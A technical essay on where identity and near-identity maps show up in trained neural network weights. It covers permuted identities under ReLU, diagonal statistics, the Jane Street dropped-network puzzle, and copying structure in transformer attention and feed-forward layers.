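A permuted identity has the smallest possible sum of squared weights, n, but so does every other orthogonal matrix. In a permuted identity, n entries account for the whole sum, while a typical orthogonal matrix spreads it over all n² entries, which gives them a magnitude of about 1/√n. For 80 hidden units that is 0.11, and even the largest of the 6,400 entries would usually be below 0.5. A plot of such a matrix looks like noise, and no reordering of its rows would produce a diagonal.

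The starting weights determine which orthogonal matrix a run arrives at. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training of a two-layer linear network for a special class of starting weights. In the notation of Sule, Spencer and Czaja (2024), in *On the limits of neural network explainability via descrambling*, the weights at time t are

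W₁(t) = RΛ₁(t)Vᵀ and W₂(t) = UΛ₂(t)Rᵀ.

Λ₁ and Λ₂ are diagonal. U and V are orthogonal matrices that describe how the targets correlate with the inputs. R is an orthogonal matrix that comes from the starting weights. Training doesn't change R because it cancels in the product W₂W₁ and so doesn't affect the error.

When the task is copying, the target equals the input and so U = V. Assume for simplicity that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong. Each diagonal entry a of Λ₁ then grows together with the matching entry b of Λ₂:

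τ da/dt = b(1 − ab) and τ db/dt = a(1 − ab),

where τ is one over the learning rate. The product ab climbs to 1 along an S-shaped curve while a² − b² stays constant. Starting from a = b = 0.1, the product reaches 0.99 after about 4.6τ. Starting from 0.2 and 0.1, the two entries end at 1.008 and 0.993, so from a small start gradient descent comes close to the least total weight even without weight decay. From 2 and 0.1 they end at 2.06 and 0.49, and W₁ isn't orthogonal.

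If all the diagonal entries end at 1, the trained W₁ is RVᵀ, which is the orthogonal matrix closest to the starting W₁. For example, with W₂ starting as the transpose of W₁:

```
W₁ at the start =  0.03  -0.01      W₁ after training =  0.8  -0.6
                   0.02   0.01                           0.6   0.8
```

Training has turned a small random matrix into a larger one that looks just as random, and the network now copies perfectly.

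Ordinary networks don't start with W₂ equal to the transpose of W₁, but training makes them nearly equal if the initial weights are small. At first W₂W₁ is negligible next to I, so each step adds ηW₂ᵀ to W₁ and ηW₁ᵀ to W₂. The sum W₁ + W₂ᵀ grows and the difference W₁ − W₂ᵀ shrinks, so the two matrices are nearly transposes of each other before the network begins to copy its input. Saxe and colleagues tested their formula on a linear network with 32 hidden units and small random initial weights, though the task was to learn a hierarchy of features, not to copy the input. The predicted learning curves were close to the simulated ones. A tanh network behaved similarly, but they think this probably depends on the task.

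### ReLU units and non-negative inputs

A ReLU between the two matrices can rule out the dense solutions. Consider a network W₂ f(W₁x) with n ReLU units and no biases that has to copy every x with no negative entries.

The rotated network from the last example fails at this. For x = (0, 1) its hidden sums are (−0.6, 0.8). ReLU turns them into (0, 0.8), and the output is (0.48, 0.64).

No other choice of W₂ would repair it, for the following reason:

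1. The output is a combination of the columns of W₂ that belong to active units. If one of the n units is off throughout some region of inputs, the outputs from that region fill at most n − 1 dimensions.
2. The inputs in the region fill n dimensions, so the network can't copy them all. Every unit must therefore be active almost everywhere.
3. If unit i had a negative weight from input j, it would be off whenever input j is large and the others are close to zero. So W₁ has no negative entries.
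4. With non-negative weights and inputs, ReLU changes nothing. The network computes W₂W₁x, and copying again requires W₂W₁ = I.

This alone doesn't make W₁ a permuted identity. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) has no negative entries, and a network with this matrix as W₁ and its inverse as W₂ copies its input perfectly. But the squared weights of the two matrices add up to 6.94, compared with 4 for a permutation matrix and its transpose.

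If we also ask for the least squared weight, W₁ has to be orthogonal, as in the linear case. And an orthogonal matrix without negative entries is a permutation matrix. *The probabilistic world* (2020) contains a short proof. The dot product of two different rows must be zero. Its terms can't be negative, so they are all zero, and no two rows have a non-zero entry in the same column. Each row has length 1, so it has at least one non-zero entry. Since there are n rows and n columns, each row has exactly one, and that entry is 1.

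The conclusion depends on rather strict conditions. The inputs have to come close to the axes, where one feature is present and the others are nearly absent. If the first input never fell below three quarters of the second, both hidden sums of the rotated network would stay non-negative and it would copy perfectly. Biases also make the dense solutions work again if the inputs are bounded. For inputs between 0 and 1, adding 0.6 to the first hidden sum keeps it from going negative, and a bias on the output can remove the effect of that addition.

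A penalty on the hidden activity discourages this trick. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) studied non-negative hidden units that represent several independent factors, each varying between −a and a. A unit that computes 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ needs a bias of 1.4a to avoid going negative, while one that computes e₁ alone varies just as much but needs a bias of only a. Larger biases raise the average squared activity, so the penalty is lowest when each unit represents at most one factor. When the factors are the inputs themselves, this solution is a permuted identity. If there are spare hidden units, some rows may appear more than once, because several weaker copies of a unit can replace it without changing the penalty.

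Whittington and colleagues corrected the published theorem for networks that reconstruct their data. It holds only if the hidden values are a linear function of the factors and the size of the read-out weights is fixed. They give an example of a non-linear, mixed representation that predicts the data equally well with half the activity. ReLU units can be non-linear, so we can't predict from the theorem what a trained ReLU network will do.

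Their experiments are more encouraging. They trained networks with one hidden layer on rotated mixtures of six independent factors, with five random starts per variant. With non-negativity and penalties on activity and weights, the hidden units came to respond to single factors. When they removed any one of these, the units stayed mixed. ReLU networks with five hidden layers also separated the factors in every layer if the data were linear mixtures, but only in later layers if they weren't. Because the inputs were mixtures, a plot of the first matrix wouldn't have shown a permuted identity. The results do support the underlying claim that non-negativity combined with these penalties favours units that each represent one factor.

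### A 4 × 4 example

The permuted identity is easiest to recognise in a small matrix. Suppose a ReLU network with four non-negative inputs has learned to copy, without any pressure towards the least weight. Its hidden units 1 to 4 read inputs 3, 1, 4 and 2, with gains of 2, 1, 0.5 and 1:

```
W₁ =  0   0   2   0          W₂ =  0    1   0   0
      1   0   0   0                0    0   0   1
      0   0   0   0.5              0.5  0   0   0
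      0   1   0   0                0    0   2   0
```

For the input (5, 3, 1, 4), the hidden values are (2, 5, 2, 3). Output 1 is unit 2, which is 5, and output 2 is unit 4, which is 3. Output 3 is half of unit 1, which is 1, and output 4 is twice unit 3, which is 4. The output is (5, 3, 1, 4), the same as the input.

The diagonals of W₁ and W₂ contain only zeros. Their product W₂W₁ is still the identity matrix, because row i of W₂ selects the one row of W₁ with a nonzero weight on input i, then undoes that row's gain.

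Listing the hidden units in the order 2, 4, 1, 3 would put the entries 1, 1, 2 and 0.5 on the diagonal of W₁. Reordering can't make the gains equal, but weight decay would equalize them. A unit with incoming gain g and outgoing gain 1/g adds g² + 1/g² to the total squared weight, and this sum is smallest at g = 1. In this example, the total would fall from 12.5 to 8.

### How much of a shuffled diagonal survives by chance

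Hidden units are equally likely to end up in any order, so a permuted identity is equally likely to be any of the n! permutation matrices. Each hidden unit has a 1/n chance of being connected to the input with the same number. With n units, an average of one bright cell lies on the diagonal, whatever the size of the layer.

| Bright cells on the diagonal | n = 4 | Large n |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 24 orders (37.5%) | 36.8% |
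| 1 | 8 of 24 (33.3%) | 36.8% |
| 2 | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18.4% |
| 3 | Impossible | 6.1% |
| All n | 1 of 24 (4.2%) | 1/n! |

In a layer of four units, exactly three bright cells can't lie on the diagonal, because the only input left for the fourth unit would be its own. In a large layer, the chance that five or more bright cells lie on the diagonal is about 1 in 270.

A missing diagonal is therefore almost no evidence against copying. The sum of the diagonal entries is a poor test for an identity, because in a permuted identity with gains of 1 it is typically 0, 1 or 2 rather than n. A better sign is that every row and every column has a single dominant entry. Random dense matrices don't have this pattern, and shuffling doesn't remove it.

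### Inputs of both signs

ReLU discards negative numbers, so a network has to carry them separately if it is to copy them. The usual construction relies on

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

Zhang and colleagues write out the identity with 2n hidden units. The top half of W₁ is I and the bottom half is −I, while W₂ is I and −I side by side. For each input, one hidden unit carries the positive part and another carries the negative part.

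Without biases, 2n is also the minimum number of hidden units. For almost any input x, copying needs at least n active units, since the outputs have to fill n dimensions. The input −x flips the sign of every hidden sum, so those units switch off and the others switch on. Copying −x also needs at least n active units, so the two groups total at least 2n.

The product W₂W₁ is now 2I rather than I, and the same is true of every bias-free ReLU network that copies signed inputs exactly. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, subtracting the output for −x from the output for x gives W₂W₁x. If the network copies both inputs, this difference is also x − (−x) = 2x, so W₂W₁ = 2I. The factor of 2 makes up for each unit being active for only half of the inputs.

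Shuffling the hidden units gives a tall version of the permuted identity. Each row of W₁ has a single nonzero entry, either 1 or −1, and each column has one 1 and one −1.

But signed inputs also let the dense solutions back in. Take any invertible matrix M, let W₁ consist of M above −M, and let W₂ be M⁻¹ and −M⁻¹ side by side. The network then computes

M⁻¹(ReLU(Mx) − ReLU(−Mx)) = M⁻¹Mx = x.

With the rotation from before as M, the input (1, −2) gives the sums (2, −1) and (−2, 1). ReLU turns these into (2, 0) and (0, 1), their difference is (2, −1), and rotating back gives (1, −2). Keeping the weights as small as possible makes M orthogonal but doesn't favour any particular orthogonal matrix, so the mixing can remain. The mixing is possible because two ReLU units with opposite weights act like one linear unit when one output is subtracted from the other.

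So for signed inputs, neither the ReLU nor weight decay forces the weights into a permuted identity. A network with 2n hidden units may copy its input exactly and still have a W₁ that looks like noise in every row order. The remaining pattern is that the rows come in pairs, each row a negative multiple of the other, and paired rows may be far apart in the plot.

### When two axes share an order

Reordering the rows and the columns of an identity matrix in the same way leaves it unchanged:

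PIPᵀ = PPᵀ = I.

If the rows follow one order P₂ and the columns another order P₁, the identity matrix becomes P₂IP₁ᵀ = P₂P₁ᵀ. This is the identity only if P₁ and P₂ are equal, so arbitrary ordering hides an identity only when the rows and columns are in different orders.

| Rows | Columns | An identity looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Inputs, in the same order | A diagonal |
| Hidden units | Inputs | A permuted identity |
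| Outputs | Hidden units | A permuted identity |
| Units of one hidden layer | Units of another hidden layer | A permuted identity |
| Units of one hidden layer | The same units in the same order | A diagonal |

In the last row of the table, an identity shows up as a diagonal even though no data fix the order of either axis, because both axes share the same coordinates. In the 4 × 4 example, the product W₁W₂, in the opposite order from before, has hidden units on both axes and is also the identity. Shuffling the hidden units turns it into PW₁W₂Pᵀ, which is still I. Mixing them also leaves it unchanged, because MIM⁻¹ = I for every invertible M, so the diagonal appears even if each coordinate is a meaningless blend.

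To make a hidden identity visible, one can multiply the two matrices that meet at the free axis, because the order of the hidden units cancels in the product:

(W₂Pᵀ)(PW₁) = W₂W₁.

Multiplying the weight matrices reveals the identity even when the permutation P is unknown. The product's rows are outputs and its columns are inputs, so the diagonal appears where each output meets the input with the same label. This works for both the permuted and the dense solutions. Researchers have also computed products of this kind for trained residual networks.

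When there is an activation function between the layers, however, the product W₂W₁ only partly describes the network. For a given input x, a bias-free ReLU network computes W₂DW₁x, where D is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each active unit and 0 for each inactive one, and the product leaves out D. In the rotated two-unit network, W₂W₁ is exactly I, but with ReLU the network turned (0, 1) into (0.48, 0.64). A diagonal in the product is good evidence that the weights contain a copying path, but we have to run the network to check that it copies its input.

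### Do networks trained to copy learn the identity?

All of this assumes that the network has learned to copy, which training on copying doesn't guarantee. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training networks on a single image, a handwritten 7 of 28 × 28 pixels, with the same image as the target. Every network they show reproduced the 7 perfectly. A network could do this by learning the identity or by learning a constant function that returns the 7 whatever the input, so they fed in other digits, pictures of clothing and artificial patterns to see what function each network had learned.

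| Network | Output on new images |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, one layer | The component along the 7, plus random noise |
| Fully connected, shallow | Mostly noise |
| Fully connected, deep | Close to the 7, whatever the input |
| Convolutional, up to 5 layers | A fairly accurate copy, with flaws at the edges |
| Convolutional, intermediate depth | Something like the outlines of the input |
| Convolutional, 20 layers | The 7, whatever the input |

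The fully connected networks were wide enough to represent the identity. They had 2,048 hidden units per layer by default, and copying 784 signed inputs through ReLU takes 1,568. Deep linear networks also tended towards the constant function, so ReLU can't fully explain that tendency.

The one-layer case explains why a single convolutional layer succeeds. A 5 × 5 filter on a greyscale image has 25 weights, and one image supplies 784 overlapping patches to train them on. If the patches are varied enough to span all 25 dimensions, the only filter with zero loss has 1 in the centre and 0 everywhere else. A fully connected layer has 784 × 784 weights and gets only one example from the same image, so training leaves nearly all of its starting noise in place. The learned identity is also easy to see in the convolutional filter because its positions have labels.

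More data helped some networks but not others. After training on 60,000 digits, a 20-layer convolutional network was reasonably good at copying patterns that did not resemble digits. Fully connected networks with one and ten layers copied new digits but failed on those patterns. Smaller training images and very large filters pushed convolutional networks towards the constant function. Networks with only three channels often lost the centre of the image, while using 1,024 channels did no harm.

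Zhang and colleagues also measured how far the weights had moved from their starting values. In a fully connected ReLU network with 11 hidden layers, the lowest five matrices had hardly changed. A heat map of those matrices would show the random starting weights, with no learned structure for a reordering to uncover. Even where a network did learn the identity, they found no evidence that its weights resembled the neat constructions with I and −I. They tested what function a network had learned, not how its weights were arranged, so the experiments don't show how often trained ReLU networks arrive at a permuted identity rather than a dense solution.

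A later experiment on a much smaller problem favoured the identity more. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (2025) trained ten models to copy points at four corners of a cube, the origin and its three neighbours. The fitted models were close to the identity at all eight corners, including the four left out of training. The four training corners exactly determine a matrix and a bias, so a linear model that fit them would have to be the identity. A more flexible model could have produced any output at the other corners, so the result suggests that these models stayed close to linear. Training on the single image of a 7 leaves even a linear model almost unconstrained, which may be why the outcome there depended so heavily on the architecture.

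## Where do near-identity maps appear in residual networks and transformers?

In a residual network, most of the copying happens outside the weight matrices. A residual block computes x + r(x), where the skip connection carries x forward unchanged and the block's weights produce only the correction r(x). A block that copies its input exactly has r(x) = 0, so all its weights can be zero and no matrix needs to resemble the identity. Researchers have still found partial identities in trained residual networks, in the products of consecutive weight matrices inside a block. These are often faint, and some have negative diagonals.

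The skip connection also determines where to look for near-identity maps, because it gives a block's input and output the same coordinates. If W_in maps this shared stream to the block's hidden units and W_out maps them back, the product W_out W_in has stream coordinates on both axes, in the same order, and doesn't depend on the order of the hidden units. Any identity component of the product therefore lies on its diagonal, at any depth in the network.

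### A trading model in 97 pieces

The trading firm Jane Street set a puzzle in which a neural network has fallen apart into its linear layers and the solver has to put them back in order. There are 97 pieces: 48 matrices of size 96 × 48, 48 of size 48 × 96, and a single row of 48 weights that can only be the last layer. The solver also gets the formula for a block,

Block(x) = x + W_out ReLU(W_in x + b_in) + b_out,

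and 10,000 rows of data, each with 48 measurements and the original network's prediction. One has to find out which W_in belongs with which W_out, and then the order of the 48 blocks. That leaves (48!)² possibilities, or about 10¹²².

Jane Street shuffled whole layers but did not reorder the hidden units inside them, so unit 12 in a W_in is still unit 12 in the matrix it was originally paired with. But the 96 units are in no meaningful order, and you can't tell from a plot of one matrix which other matrix it belongs with.

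Park (2026), in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, trained a new network of the same design on the same data, so that he knew which matrices belonged together. In every block, the product W_out W_in had a visible diagonal of negative entries. He then scored all 48 × 48 candidate pairs from the puzzle by their diagonal dominance ratio,

|tr(W_out W_in)| / ‖W_out W_in‖,

where the trace tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The 48 true pairs scored between 1.76 and 3.28, and the 2,256 false pairs between 0.00 and 0.58. Picking the highest score in each row was enough to recover every pair. Park also ran the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one pairing, as a guarantee.

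To recover the order of the blocks, Park first sorted them by the Frobenius norm of W_out, which tends to grow with depth. In eleven GPT-2-type language models, this norm rises almost linearly, according to *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026). Park then swapped neighbouring blocks whenever that brought the output closer to the original predictions, and after 72 swaps the error was zero.

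Other people solved the puzzle with the same product. Arkved, in *I dropped a neural net*, divided the sum of the absolute values on the diagonal by the norm of the off-diagonal entries. *Humpty Dumpty Successfully Annealed with Aid of Hungarian Algorithm and SVD* (2026) describes a score built from singular vectors, but this score equals ‖W_out W_in‖, so it gives the diagonal no special weight. By that score, only 4 of the 48 true partners came first in their row, and the median true partner came 12th. The Hungarian algorithm still recovered all 48 pairs because it doesn't let two matrices share a partner. Park's ratio divides by the same norm, so a larger norm for true pairs can only lower their scores. The clear gap between true and false pairs must therefore come from the trace.

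### How much of the product is an identity?

The trace of a random 48 × 48 matrix is the sum of 48 independent entries, so its typical size is √48 times that of one entry. The Frobenius norm is about 48 times the size of one entry, so the ratio of the trace to the norm is typically 1/√48, or about 0.14. Among 2,256 random matrices, the highest ratio would usually be a little above 0.5, so the false pairs' maximum of 0.58 is close to what chance would produce.

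At the other extreme, a multiple of the identity has a ratio of √48, or 6.93. Park's true pairs reach less than half of that. To see what this means, split the product into a multiple of the identity and a remainder E whose diagonal sums to zero:

W_out W_in = −εI + E, with ε = |tr(W_out W_in)|/48.

The squared norm is then 48ε² + ‖E‖², and the identity's share of it is the squared ratio divided by 48.

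| 48 × 48 matrix | Diagonal dominance ratio | Identity's share of squared norm |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple of the identity | 6.93 | 100% |
| Highest true pair | 3.28 | 22% |
| Lowest true pair | 1.76 | 6% |
| Highest false pair | 0.58 | 0.7% |
| Random matrix, typical | 0.14 | 0.04% |
| Permuted identity with one bright cell on the diagonal | 0.14 | 0.04% |

So between 78% and 94% of the squared norm of a true pair's product comes from something other than an identity. The diagonal is still easy to see because its share is concentrated in 48 cells, while the remainder is spread over 2,304. The average diagonal entry is about 1.8 times as large as a typical entry of the remainder in the weakest true pair, and about 3.7 times as large in the strongest. The term "near-identity" therefore fits such a matrix only loosely. Arkved also notes that the product of a true pair is not a perfect identity.

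The last row of the table shows that the ratio doesn't distinguish a permuted identity from noise, so the method depends on the shared stream to give the product's two outer axes the same order. In a network without skip connections, those axes would usually have unrelated orders, and the ratio wouldn't detect even an exact copy.

### Why the trace is negative

Park derives the minus sign from dynamical isometry, the condition that a layer on average neither stretches nor shrinks small changes to its input. Gradients can pass through many layers of a network close to this condition without exploding or vanishing.

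A rotation is the simplest example. Suppose a block without a ReLU rotates a two-dimensional stream by 30 degrees. The skip connection already supplies the identity, so the weights have to supply the difference:

```
rotation =  0.866  -0.5        correction = -0.134  -0.5
            0.5     0.866                    0.5    -0.134
```

The correction mostly moves a vector perpendicular to its original direction. That alone would make the vector longer, so the correction also subtracts a small multiple of the original vector, which puts −0.134 on the diagonal. Here the identity component accounts for 6.7% of the correction's squared norm, close to the value for Park's weakest pair.

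The general argument has four steps:

1. Write J for the matrix that describes how the correction r(x) responds to a small change in x. For a ReLU block, J = W_out D W_in, where the diagonal matrix D again has a 1 for each active unit. The whole block responds with I + J.
2. Isometry on average means that (I + J)ᵀ(I + J) averages to I over the inputs. Multiplying out, the average of J + Jᵀ + JᵀJ is zero.
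3. The trace of JᵀJ is ‖J‖², so twice the average trace of J equals minus the average of ‖J‖².
4. If each hidden unit is active for half of the inputs, D averages to ½I, and the average trace of J is ½ tr(W_out W_in). Therefore tr(W_out W_in) = −(average of ‖J‖²), which is negative unless the block ignores its input.

Park states the result only for the trace, which could be negative because of a few large negative entries among many small positive ones. But his assumptions also imply a result for each diagonal entry. Without the sum in step 2, diagonal entry i of W_out W_in equals minus the average squared length of column i of J. No diagonal entry could then be positive, so a clearly positive one would show that the assumptions fail for that block. The entries can still differ in size, so W_out W_in need not be a multiple of the identity.

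The sign would be the same if the rate of activity in step 4 were something other than one half, provided all units shared it. If the rates differ, units that are rarely active can add positive amounts to the trace of W_out W_in without changing the average of J much, so the sign is no longer certain. Park plots the units' activity to support the assumption.

The evidence for isometry is weaker, because Park assumes it for this network without measuring it. His published numbers allow a rough check. The average of ‖J‖² can't be smaller than the squared norm of the average J, which is ¼‖W_out W_in‖². Under isometry, the squared ratio must therefore be at least a quarter of the trace's absolute value. The traces run from −13.5 to −7.4, so the blocks need ratios of at least 1.84 and 1.36 at the two ends. The measured ratios run from 1.76 to 3.28, so the ranges are compatible with isometry, but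 many networks that aren't isometric would also satisfy this bound.

The minus sign could also come from blocks that shrink the stream. A block that halves every coordinate has the correction −½x, and its product also has a negative diagonal, but the block isn't an isometry. The Jane Street network reduces 48 measurements to one number, so it may discard information along the way. Computing (I + J)ᵀ(I + J) for each block on the 10,000 data rows would show whether the blocks are closer to isometries or to shrinking maps.

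### Feed-forward layers in transformers

A transformer's feed-forward layers have the same form as Park's blocks, with a normalisation step in front. If training with skip connections generally produced the negative trace, it should appear there too.

The evidence is mixed even in small image networks. Trockman and Kolter (2026), in *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs*, trained about 10,000 tiny networks of the convolutional ConvNeXt design, with different random starts, and measured which weights varied together across the population. They did the same for small vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat the patches as tokens. In the vision transformers, the matrices into and out of the hidden layer were anti-correlated, as a negative trace would require. In the ConvNeXts they weren't. (A ConvNeXt block also contains a convolution, which the product of the two matrices leaves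 out.)

The trace of W_out W_in is a sum with one term per hidden unit, the dot product of that unit's incoming and outgoing weights. A unit with a positive term adds more of the direction it detects, and a unit with a negative term removes some of it. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, measured the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors for every unit in twelve open language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones.

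In all twelve models, the median cosine was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last few. This suggests that the trace is positive in much of each model, the opposite of what Park found in all 48 blocks of his network. The median doesn't quite determine the sign of the trace, because units with large weights contribute more to the sum.

Units in these models have a third weight vector, the gate. Each unit uses the gate to compute a second weighted sum, passes it through a function similar to ReLU, and multiplies the result by its ordinary weighted sum. Park's proof doesn't apply directly to such units, since the gate's output can take many values besides 0 and 1. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all units had outgoing weights whose cosine with at least one of their two incoming vectors was above 0.5 or below -0.5, and in layers 7 to 11 about half did. In more than 80%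 of these units, the outgoing weights pointed in a similar direction to the ordinary incoming weights, and the gate was roughly perpendicular to both. Chance can't explain this alignment, because two random directions in a stream with thousands of coordinates would have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

Exact copying is still rare, because the cosines are almost never close to 1. Gerstner and Schütze think many units add something related to what they detect, such as "Dublin" when the stream contains "Ireland". They also found a late-layer unit in OLMo-7B that detects that "review" is coming next and promotes that word.

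The pattern seems to depend on the design of the units. Gerstner and Schütze point out that earlier work on GPT-2, an older model without gates, found the removing units mostly in the early layers. So residual networks don't always have a negative trace or follow a fixed sequence of signs.

### Near-identities in attention

An attention head has two matrix products whose rows and columns both correspond to dimensions of the residual stream. The query-key product W_Q W_Kᵀ determines the attention score between two tokens, and the value-output product W_V W_O determines what the head adds to the stream. If the query-key product were a positive multiple of the identity, the score would be proportional to the dot product of the two tokens' vectors, and each token would attend mostly to itself and to similar tokens. If the value-output product were a negative multiple of the identity, the head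 would subtract a fraction of whatever it attended to.

Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, found approximately this combination in ViT-Tiny, a vision transformer with 12 layers and three heads per layer. The model had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. In their plots, many of the query-key products had a clearly positive diagonal, and the value-output products tended to have a clearly negative one. Both diagonals faded in the deeper layers. Larger vision transformers showed the same pattern. In GPT-2 the diagonals were less clear and often had the opposite signs, negative for query-key and positive for value-output. When they trained ViT-Tiny from scratch on the much smaller CIFAR-10 collection, the diagonals were far less prominent, so the architecture alone doesn't produce them.

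These observations come from looking at heat maps, without a score like Park's. A single head's product also can't be close to a full identity, because its rank is at most the head's dimension, as *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) notes. For a matrix of rank r in a stream of d coordinates, the identity's share of the squared norm is at most r/d. This limit is a third for ViT-Tiny, which has 64-dimensional heads and a stream of 192, and about 3% for a language model with 128-dimensional heads and a stream of 4,096. The closest such a language model's head can get to the identity is to copy one 128-dimensional part of the stream and drop the rest.

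Trockman and Kolter multiplied the full value and output matrices, which sums the products of all the heads in a layer. This sum can have full rank, but it can also hide differences between heads. In a layer with three heads, for example, its diagonal would be negative if two heads strongly subtracted their input and the third copied it.

They then tested whether the pattern is useful in itself. In what they call mimetic initialisation, a network starts with random weights that already have these diagonals:

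W_Q W_Kᵀ ≈ 0.7Z + 0.7I and W_V W_O ≈ 0.4Z′ − 0.4I,

where Z and Z′ are random matrices whose entries have variance 1/d. A singular value decomposition splits each target into its two factors. With equal coefficients, the noise and the identity contribute equally to the squared norm of each target. The identity's share of the value-output product is thus about half, more than twice the share in Park's strongest pair.

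On CIFAR-10, this initialization raised the accuracy of a ViT-Tiny with six heads from 86.7% to 91.4%. Using a positive diagonal for the value-output product lowered the accuracy to 89.7%. Copying the attention weights and position signals from a model pretrained on ImageNet gave 91.2%, no better than the formula. On ImageNet, accuracy rose by up to 4.1 percentage points with one training recipe but by only about half a point with a longer, more elaborate one. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell only from 28.87 to 28.21, and imitating GPT-2's positive value-output diagonal brought no improvement.

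Trockman and Kolter suggest that a negative diagonal helps with images because it lets a patch subtract its surroundings, as an edge detector does. In a related test, they added a learned convolution to the attention pattern and reached 89.9% accuracy, which dropped to 75% when they forced all the convolution's weights to be positive. They later initialized feed-forward layers with another near-identity, the anti-correlation found in small vision transformers, but this didn't improve training. A diagonal in trained weights is therefore not necessarily one the network needed.

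### Copying heads and their eigenvalues

In language models, a head can help prediction simply by copying, because a word that has appeared once in a text is likely to appear again. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, looked for this in small transformers with one or two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. For each head they followed the whole path from an attended token to the prediction. With vectors written as columns, it is

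M = W_U W_O W_V W_E,

where W_E turns a token into a stream vector and W_U turns a stream vector into a score for every possible next token. M has about 50,000 rows and as many columns. Both axes list the vocabulary in the same order, so unlike the stream's coordinates they have labels. A diagonal entry is the amount by which attending to a token raises that same token's score.

Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to summarise such a large matrix. A vector v is an eigenvector of M, with eigenvalue λ, if Mv = λv. A positive λ means that some weighted combination of tokens raises its own score. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones. In the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, and their matrices' largest entries confirmed that these heads copied.

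The trace of a matrix equals the sum of its eigenvalues, so this measure is closely related to the numerator of Park's ratio. It also fails to detect copies in a different order. For example, shifting every token by one place in a circle is a permuted identity, but its eigenvalues are spread evenly around zero in the complex plane, so they sum to zero.

Elhage and colleagues caution that positive eigenvalues show copying only on average. The eigenvectors of M needn't be perpendicular to each other, and then a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some tokens when the head attends to them. For example,

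```
M =  4   3
    -2  -1
```

has eigenvalues 1 and 2. Attending to the first token raises its own score by 4, but attending to the second lowers its own score by 1 and raises the other's by 3. The diagonal entries and the share of tokens that raise their own score the most are alternative measures. In their models all of these pointed towards copying, though they don't regard any as a complete definition. In slightly larger models they also saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which is copying in a looser sense.

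The two-layer model provided a better test. Some of its heads were induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. This requires a near-identity map on both the query-key side, which has to match equal tokens (with the help of an earlier head that passes along each token's predecessor), and the value-output side, which has to copy. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues on both sides. Elhage and colleagues had picked these heads because they interacted strongly with an earlier head, but that didn't guarantee the result, since a strong interaction could just as well have had negative eigenvalues.

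Elhage and colleagues also saw hints of the opposite behaviour in other models. Some heads attended mainly to the current token and had large negative eigenvalues, and some feed-forward units had outgoing weights nearly opposite to their incoming ones. The researchers suggest that these heads and units clear information from the residual stream to make room for more. This resembles the rival explanation for Park's negative diagonals.

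In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) studied larger models and measured how symmetric W_Q W_Kᵀ is, meaning how nearly it equals its transpose. They compared encoders such as BERT, which learn to fill in missing words from the words on both sides, with decoders such as GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral, which predict the next word from the words before it. The matrix was consistently more symmetric in encoders. In decoders, a few of its columns had much larger norms than the rest.

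Saponati and colleagues attribute the difference to how training changes the product. Each time the model uses token j to predict token i, the update adds a multiple of x_i x_jᵀ, where x_i and x_j are the tokens' stream vectors. An encoder also uses i to predict j, which adds roughly the transpose, so the sum is nearly symmetric. A decoder uses only the earlier token to predict the later one.

Every multiple of the identity is symmetric, so a strong identity component in the query-key product would normally make the product more symmetric. Decoders' low symmetry scores therefore suggest that this component is small in most of their layers. High symmetry would not imply a large component, because a symmetric matrix can have no identity component. With rotary encodings, which Llama 3 and Mistral use, the plain product W_Q W_Kᵀ gives only a token's attention score with itself. The rotation between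 the two factors changes all other scores, so a head could match similar tokens at one specific distance without a visible diagonal in the plain product.

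## Are networks that compute the same thing just reorderings of each other?

If two networks compute exactly the same function, they are usually reorderings of each other, apart from the sign flips or rescalings that their activation function allows. Theorems show this for tanh networks under mild conditions and for many ReLU networks under stricter ones. Two networks trained separately on the same task behave alike but don't compute exactly the same function. Reordering one of them often makes the pair similar enough for their weights to be averaged, but most of the difference between the weights remains.

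### Theorems for tanh networks

Sussmann (1992) settled the case of a single hidden tanh layer. Such a network with n units and one output computes

y = v₁ tanh(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₙ tanh(wₙ·x + bₙ) + c.

His theorem requires that no unit is redundant. Each unit must have a nonzero outgoing weight vᵢ and at least one nonzero incoming weight in wᵢ, and no two units may have the same incoming weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones. Any other network with n tanh units that computes the same function can then differ only in the order of its units and in which units have their signs flipped. The 48 equivalent forms of a three-unit tanh layer are therefore the only ones.

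The conditions are necessary. If v₂ is zero, for example, unit 2 can have any incoming weights at all. If two units have the same incoming weights and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. (Networks with redundant units are the subject of *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023).)

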